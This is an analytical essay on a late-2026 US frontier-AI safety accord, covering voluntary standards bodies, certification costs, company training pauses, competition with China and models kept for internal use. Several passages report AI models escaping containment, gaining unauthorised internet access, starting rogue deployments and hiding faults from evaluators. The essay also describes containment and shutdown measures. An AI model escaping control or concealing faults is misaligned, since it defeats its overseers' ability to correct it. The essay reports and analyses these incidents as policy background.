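The early release is bad for society as a whole but profitable for the company, unless the company has to pay for the damage. Liability would change the company's incentive only if a court could trace the harm to the model and the company could afford to pay. A small developer that caused $20 billion of damage would go bankrupt.

In its defence, the administration argues that cooperation works better than regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance made this case on the day of the signing. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, more modestly called the accord "a start".

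Another practical argument for industry standards is that six companies can revise one quickly if they agree. Congress hasn't agreed on a law, and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

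The accord's value depends partly on what would have happened without it. Even loosely defined audits are better than no new rules, but the accord could leave the public worse protected if lawmakers treat it as a reason to stop working on binding rules. The text allows for a stricter system, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Safety frameworks followed a similar path from the voluntary Seoul commitments to California's law. But the accord sets no date or condition for turning its promises into law.

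### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

The reported name of the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already planning is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American brokers. FINRA has much more power than most industry groups. In outline, it works like this:

1. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join. About 3,000 firms are members, and their fees pay for FINRA's work.
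2. FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as how brokers advertise and what they may recommend to a customer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve most of them.
3. FINRA's examiners inspect members' records, and its software looks for suspicious trades.
4. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member that breaks the rules. It can also bar an individual broker from working for any member firm. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

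Some of this would suit AI. Member fees could pay for specialists whom a government agency might struggle to hire, and the specialists could update technical rules more often than a legislature. Inspectors who regularly visited several laboratories would also notice when one company's safeguards had fallen behind the others'.

FINRA's power, however, comes mainly from the law. A broker that leaves FINRA loses most of its business, while an AI developer that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models. The three companies also hope to launch without government oversight, according to The Information, so no public agency would approve their rules or hear appeals. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 members without endangering its budget, but a body funded equally by three members would lose a third of its income if it expelled one.

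Customers could supply some of the missing pressure. If large banks, insurers and government departments bought only from certified developers, membership would become almost compulsory. Contracts and insurance terms already tend to have this effect on NIST's voluntary standards.

Congress could also require developers to join the body, but a public agency would then probably have to oversee it. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because FINRA, a private body, probably could not lawfully use that much government power without supervision.

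Public supervision would also help with competition law. Rival companies that agree to delay their products risk a lawsuit, even if their motive is safety. American courts have protected some financial self-regulation from such claims, partly because the SEC supervises it. A private AI body would not have this protection unless Congress provided it.

The accord has since made the body's role less clear. The accord's six signatories promised to meet regularly and write standards, which the three companies also want their new body to do, but the accord doesn't name an organisation for this work. The three companies could offer their body to the other signatories, or the industry could end up with two sets of standards.

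The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are a newer voluntary effort. They are at most a few days old, so there is no record yet of whether anyone follows them.

### Whether certification favours large firms

A common objection to heavy certification is that large companies can afford it and small ones can't. Suppose certification costs $4 million a year in staff time, audits and paperwork. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue and a start-up with $20 million, the burden would be:

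large company: $4 million ÷ $40 billion = 0.01% of revenue

start-up: $4 million ÷ $20 million = 20% of revenue

The cost of following the rules might force a start-up to give up a product, while a large company would hardly notice it. The largest companies would also write the rules, so they could unintentionally exclude others by requiring the equipment and procedures they already have.

Small developers already have a related complaint about the US government. In August 2026, the White House agreed on a separate voluntary framework for government review of frontier models after meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The government kept the rules private, which made smaller laboratories unhappy, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. This prevents companies that haven't seen the rules from budgeting for them or arguing that they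 are unfair.

The usual way to limit the burden of certification on small companies is to apply the strictest rules only to the most capable models. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for dentists would then need little or no certification. This works well if the rules depend on what a model can do, but less well if customers begin to demand a certificate from every supplier, the same pressure that would make a voluntary body effective.

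There is little reason to excuse a small company from testing if it trains a dangerous model, since the company's size doesn't make a biological weapon less harmful. The body could charge fees in proportion to revenue, or use large firms' fees to pay for small firms' tests. Giving small developers and independent experts seats on the body would make it harder for the three founders to design rules around their own products.

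### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Audits and certificates are meant to make development safer at whatever speed companies choose, while the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* addresses the speed. It had 1,178 signatories at first and later more than 1,200, including Anthropic's chief science officer and OpenAI's chief scientist.

These signatures carry some weight because people who run research at two competing companies signed the same statement. Slowing down could hurt their employers, so they are hard to dismiss as outsiders with nothing to lose. But they signed as individuals, and a chief scientist's signature doesn't commit the company to cancelling a training run or the board to approving a delay.

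"Pacing" can also mean several things. A company could train its next model later, train it on schedule but release it later, or stop using its newest models to speed up its own research. Delaying a release gives society more time to prepare for a model that already exists, while delaying training postpones the model itself but puts the company at a greater disadvantage if its rivals keep going.

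By September, the idea of slowing frontier development had reached the chief executives. According to webindia123, the White House meeting followed suggestions from technology leaders that companies should slow this work or risk losing control of it. The accord the chief executives signed has four layers, none of which mentions the pace of development.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work since the statement appeared. The table draws on Axios's August report on OpenAI's safety rules, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November).

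| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
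| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for research on capabilities | The first 14 days, as an experiment |

OpenAI's September pause was a response to a research model gaining limited access to the internet. The company needed to contain its models better before resuming. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, 1,000 agents each taking one action per second could take 35,000 actions.

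Anthropic's delay of pretraining is closer to what "pacing" suggests. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so delaying it should postpone the finished model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues.

These pauses are better evidence of the companies' intentions than a signature, because the companies had to give something up. They also show that a frontier developer can stop and restart a major training programme. But both companies chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay served safety or whether the company also needed the time for other reasons, such as a chip shortage.

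### Why six weeks may amount to three days

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose company A would develop a dangerous capability on day 300, and company B would develop it on day 303. If A pauses for 42 days, it gets there on day 342, but B still gets there on day 303. The capability first appears on whichever date is earlier:

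only A pauses: min(300 + 42, 303) = day 303

both pause: min(300 + 42, 303 + 42) = day 342

The world gains three days if only A pauses and the full 42 if both do. These numbers are invented, and a real estimate would depend on many other things, such as how much useful research a company can do while its largest training run is paused. But the example shows why advocates of slowing down care so much about getting every leading developer to take part.

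Even if the delay doesn't move the date, it could prevent a disaster if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a flaw that would have let someone steal its next model. It also matters which company gets there first. In the example, A's pause puts B ahead, and whether that is good depends on whether B has the better safeguards.

### Whether one company should slow down alone

A careful company has a good reason to slow down even if no one else does, because it is responsible for what its own models do. If it can't contain a model, training a stronger one adds a new danger, whatever its rivals do. One company's pause can also make it easier for others to follow. Employees at a rival can point to it, and investors learn that a pause doesn't ruin a company.

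The best argument against slowing down alone is that the lead may go to whoever worries least, which Anthropic argued in February when it dropped its promise to pause. A company that falls behind also has less influence on industry standards. Anthropic's six-week delay in November therefore looks like a change of direction, but it is short enough that Anthropic may be able to make important repairs and still keep its place among the leaders.

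Financial pressure makes longer pauses harder. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who invested for growth may tolerate six weeks without it, but perhaps not a year. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay avoids pressure from public shareholders, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

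A conditional promise avoids part of the problem. A company could commit to stop for three months if its main rivals do the same, and it would lose little if they refused. The rivals would need a way to confirm that everyone had stopped, and probably some protection from competition law.

### Competition with China

Even if all six signatories slowed down, Chinese developers could continue. The argument for keeping up the pace is that powerful AI may determine which country is stronger, economically and militarily. If American companies stop, dangerous models may still be built, but by companies that American law and public opinion cannot influence. Amodei, who favours slowing down, also speaks of winning the race safely.

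People who favour a slowdown can reply that a lead is useful partly because it gives companies time to pause. If American companies were six months ahead, a six-week pause would still leave them about four and a half months ahead. However, nobody knows the exact size of the lead, and repeated pauses would eventually eliminate it.

The effect of an American slowdown depends on how Chinese developers make progress. If they rely heavily on copying the answers of American models, slower American releases would slow them too, but if they advance mainly through their own research, an American pause would let them catch up. The same uncertainty affects whether to delay training or release, since nobody can copy the answers of a model that only its developer's employees can use.

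An agreement between the two countries would avoid this dilemma, but the signals are mixed. After a summit with President Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. But when Trump announced the accord, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Trump gave no details, so it isn't clear whether the guardrails would limit training.

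Any limit on training would need a way to detect cheating. Each country can see the other's large data centres in satellite images, but the images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Whether governments should enforce the rules

Unlike voluntary schemes, government enforcement applies to companies that would rather not take part. In the example of companies A and B, a law could require both to pause and so save the 42 days. A government can also demand documents, protect employees who report problems, and punish a company that lies to an auditor. Careful companies have a reason to want enforcement, since it prevents less careful rivals from profiting by ignoring the rules.

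Opponents doubt that officials know enough to use these powers well. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. A government that can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one might block useful products, or approve dangerous ones and give the public false confidence. Laws are also slow to change, so a rule that measures danger by computing power could become useless if companies learn to build equally dangerous models with much less of it.

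Congress could avoid some of these problems by requiring each large developer to have an independent audit, publish a summary and correct serious faults, while leaving a specialist body to write and update the tests. This would make the accord's third layer enforceable without asking members of Congress to decide how well a filter should work. The specialist body would need to be independent enough to fail a company that helps fund it.

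The US government is paying more attention to AI but has so far not created such duties. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that national security will be the priority.

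### Models kept for internal use

A company can slow its releases without slowing its research. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

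The case for keeping such models inside the company is that far fewer people could misuse them. A criminal can't ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon, and a rival can't copy its answers. The company could still use the model for beneficial work, such as finding flaws in widely used software, and share the results. It would also have more time to develop safeguards before releasing the model.

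But keeping a model internal does nothing to stop it from acting against its developer's wishes. Anthropic told Axios that internal use does not make a model safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The incidents behind the accord's hacking clause support the point about safety, since they involved models that were being tested. An internal model may have more dangerous access than a public one, because employees may let it write the company's code or work on its successor. METR also found that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments.

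Models kept for internal use could also make a race harder to see. If a company's best model speeds up its research, the next model will arrive sooner, and the gap between what the company has and what the public knows about will grow. Governments might then base their rules on public models that are a generation or more out of date. Customers and independent researchers would also lose the chance to find faults the company had missed.

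Two company measures address this directly. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model in capabilities research, and studies how the model behaves in the meantime. Two weeks may be too short to detect a model that hides its faults, but the wait applies at the point where the model could start to speed up development of its successor.

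The accord could also cover internal models, because its first layer applies during training as well as deployment. It doesn't say whether "deployment" includes giving a model to a company's own staff. An external auditor who examined only released products might never see the company's most powerful system.
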